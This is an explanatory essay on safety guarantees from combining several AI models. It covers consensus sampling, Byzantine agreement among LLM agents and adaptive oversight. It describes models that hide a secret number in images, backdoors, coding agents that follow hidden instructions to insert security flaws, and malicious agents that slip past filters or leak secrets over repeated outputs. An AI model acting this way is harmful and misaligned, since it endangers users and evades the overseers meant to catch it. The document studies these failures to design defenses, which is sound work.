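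The developer has k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models the guarantee relies on as safe, though the developer doesn't need to know which ones. The second, R, is the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
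3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is not accepted, start again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

The acceptance ratio is 1 if all the models give y the same probability, and close to zero if only one model is likely to produce y.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its chance of producing a harmful output. This holds even if an attacker controls all the other models.

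The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the chance of drawing y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio gives the chance of drawing and accepting y, which is the average of the s smallest probabilities. With R attempts, the chance of returning y is therefore at most R times that average. For each harmful output, the sum of the s smallest probabilities is no more than the sum for any fixed set of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful outputs gives the bound. The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

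Each attempt succeeds with probability Z, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. To calculate Z, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each possible output, then sum these averages over all outputs. To bound the probability of abstaining, Kalai and colleagues define the *overlap* of a set of models as the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them assigns. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that share no output. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s.

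For example, if two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The system then abstains at most 90% of the time with one attempt and at most 35% with ten. But with ten attempts, the system's risk can be up to ten times the safe models' average. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce abstention without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

### An example with one unsafe model

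Suppose three models comply with a harmful request with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, and can output only "comply" or "refuse". The developer sets s = 2 and R = 3.

For "comply", the two smallest probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, which average 0.015. For "refuse", the models' probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.1, and the two smallest average 0.54. Z is therefore 0.555. The algorithm accepts a draw of "comply" with probability 0.015 / 0.31 = 4.8% and a draw of "refuse" with probability 0.54 / 0.69 = 78.3%.

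The system abstains in 0.445³ = 8.8% of cases. In the other 91.2%, it complies with probability 0.015 / 0.555 = 2.7%, so it complies in about 2.5% of all cases, below the proven limit of 3 × 0.015 = 4.5%. The table compares this with other settings and rules.

| Rule | Complies | Refuses | Abstains | Proven limit on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 31.0% | 69.0% | – | – |
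| Consensus sampling, s = 2, R = 1 | 1.5% | 54.0% | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2, R = 3 | 2.5% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 2, R = 10 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0.03% | 15.0% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 1, R = 3 | 2.7% | 26.8% | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote | 2.7% | 97.3% | – | – |
| One-refusal veto | 0.02% | 99.98% | – | – |

The proven limit on harmful compliance keeps rising with more attempts, although actual compliance levels off at 2.7%. Relying on only one safe model lowers the limit from 4.5% to 3.0%, but in this case the system would abstain most of the time and comply slightly more often.

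A plain majority vote does about as well as consensus sampling in this example, and a veto does far better. When the only question is whether to comply, a developer can count refusals. Consensus sampling is more useful when a harmful output looks the same as a harmless one, so there are no refusals to count.

Consensus sampling can also block harmless requests. If two models comply with a harmless request 95% of the time and a third, overcautious model complies 5% of the time, consensus sampling with the same settings refuses 8.3% of the time and abstains another 9.1%. A majority vote would refuse 9.3% of the time.

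### Why identical copies gain nothing

Consensus sampling has the same risk as a single copy when all the copies share the same weights, prompt and context. Such copies give every output the same probability, so the acceptance ratio is always 1 and the algorithm returns its first draw. If one copy complies with a request 20% of the time, so does the group, however many copies it has. A rule that refuses whenever any of three such copies refuses would comply only 0.8% of the time, because the copies' responses can differ by chance. Consensus sampling instead compares the underlying probabilities, which are identical.

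Copies of a model can assign different probabilities to the same output when their contexts differ. If only one of three copies has read a persuasive message or a planted instruction, its probabilities change, but the other two limit what it can make the system output. If all three have read the same message, as in the safety panels, this protection disappears. Kalai and colleagues suggest giving copies different system instructions, each aimed at different kinds of harm, though the copies would still have shared blind spots.

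### The image experiment and the limits of the method

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates pictures as a series of tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in its images. The number did not visibly alter the pictures, but a decoder recovered it from all 150. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

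With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no unsafe images for any of 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

The test was easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0, which made it simple to detect. The two ordinary sources were the same model with the same prompt, so they overlapped perfectly. Z is therefore about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.3%, which fit the results given the small sample. The experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often different models would agree.

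Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Two safe models can give equally good answers in different words, and over a long text even small differences in style can make the overlap almost zero. The problem may be smaller if models continue whatever style a text begins with, but Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found very little overlap, even between models trained by the same method. Because refusals tend to be short and alike while full answers vary, the system would probably abstain most on requests that call for a long answer, many of which are harmless.

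Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. For example, large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. Overlap is also higher for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the safest models are. It works well against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. But some jailbreaks work on many models. If the two safest of three models each comply with a jailbreak 40% of the time, the limit with R = 3 is 120%, which guarantees nothing because compliance can't exceed 100% anyway.

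Repeated use weakens the protection too, because the bound applies to each prompt separately. In the example with one unsafe model, someone who sent the request 100 times would get at least one compliant answer about 92% of the time. Repeated outputs can also leak a secret piece by piece. Each output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or two bits when R = 3. Each credit card number in the image experiment took 67 bits, so leaking one would take at least 34 outputs.

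### Agreement among unreliable machines

Computer scientists have studied the related problem of how several machines can agree on a value by exchanging messages since around 1980. Some of the machines may fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending false messages. The field calls the faulty machines *Byzantine*. According to the classical theorem, an algorithm can guarantee agreement only if there are at least 3B + 1 machines in total, where B is the number of Byzantine ones. Four machines can tolerate one Byzantine machine, and seven can tolerate two.

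This is a stricter requirement than a safe majority because no trusted program counts the votes, and a dishonest machine can send different messages to different machines. Consensus sampling and vetoes avoid this difficulty by having one program collect all the answers, so their members never have to agree among themselves.

The classical theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but language models talking to one another don't necessarily follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was faulty or had a reason to prefer one number, but only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were stalled discussions rather than wrong values. With the larger of the two Qwen3 models tested, just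 mentioning that some agents might be malicious lowered the rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%.

A fixed rule for filtering proposals can help agents agree when some of them are malicious. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of malicious ones. Before each honest agent read the others' proposals, a filter removed the B highest and B lowest. With four malicious agents, well within the classical limit, the filter raised agreement from three of ten runs to all ten. It kept working beyond the limit, but only because these attackers proposed extreme numbers. An attacker who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past it.

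Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety. If every honest copy fails to recognize the same harmful request, even a perfect agreement algorithm will make them all comply. The choice between refusing and complying has no middle value, so a filter that discards extremes can't be applied to it directly.

Some recent systems assume that faults are less severe. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's mistakes like crashes because they are not malicious, so it uses 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f errors. Seven agents could then tolerate three errors instead of two. But a crashed machine stops, while a mistaken model still votes for the wrong answer. Majority voting among seven agents can tolerate three wrong votes, but it fails when all seven share the same blind spot.

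*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language models exceeded the classical limit on arithmetic problems, keeping the right answer with up to six of seven agents malicious. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible attackers. An honest agent can also check arithmetic for itself. On safety questions, success depended more on how well connected the agents were. The paper's method gives more weight to confident agents, but *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that a malicious agent can report high confidence. In the 2026 paper's method, the agent that receives an answer assesses it instead.

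### Guarantees for agents that keep acting

Conformal risk control fixes a threshold before the system goes into use, so it can't respond when users change their behaviour. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the system's caution after every action. A main agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be, and one of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, also scores each action. The more an action's scores differ from those of the fallback, the larger its penalty. The system takes the action with the highest value of

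usefulness − λ × penalty

where λ sets the level of caution. After each action, the system observes the harm ℓ, from 0 to 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate and η is the step size. With a 5% target, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95η, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the effect of one harmful one. Once λ is high enough, the fallback always wins and no further harm occurs, so λ can't keep rising. In the long run, then, at most about one action in 20 can be harmful.

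Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm after t + 1 actions is at most α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1 / (t + 1). The proof makes no assumption about where the requests come from, so it covers users who adapt. But it requires the overseers to score every other action differently from the fallback, though their scores can be crude.

In a test on 300 software problems, ten weaker models oversaw a coding agent that sometimes followed hidden instructions to add a security flaw. With a 5% target for accepting flawed code, the system accepted it in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Without oversight, it accepted flawed code in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the problems. Always choosing the fallback solved 12.0%, so at this target the system lost most of the agent's advantage over the fallback. A majority vote with a self-adjusting threshold did about as well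 under steady conditions, but it accepted far more flawed code than intended when the share of flawed proposals suddenly rose from 20% to 80%. The overseers' penalty kept the rate of accepted flaws within about two points of the target.

For harmful compliance, a refusal is a natural fallback. But the system needs feedback soon after each action on whether the action did harm, and developers often get this information late or never. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds when the feedback has short delays and random errors. A judge that consistently misses one kind of harm would be a more serious problem, because λ would fall when it should rise.

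An average over all requests can also hide compliance with the harmful ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, a system can comply with all of them and still meet a 5% limit on harm. After 1,000 harmless requests, the next 50 could all end in harm without exceeding the limit, since 50 of 1,050 is 4.8%. A developer could count only harmful requests, but would then need a reliable way to identify them. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where a single failure is too many. For those, they recommend separate checks on each action.
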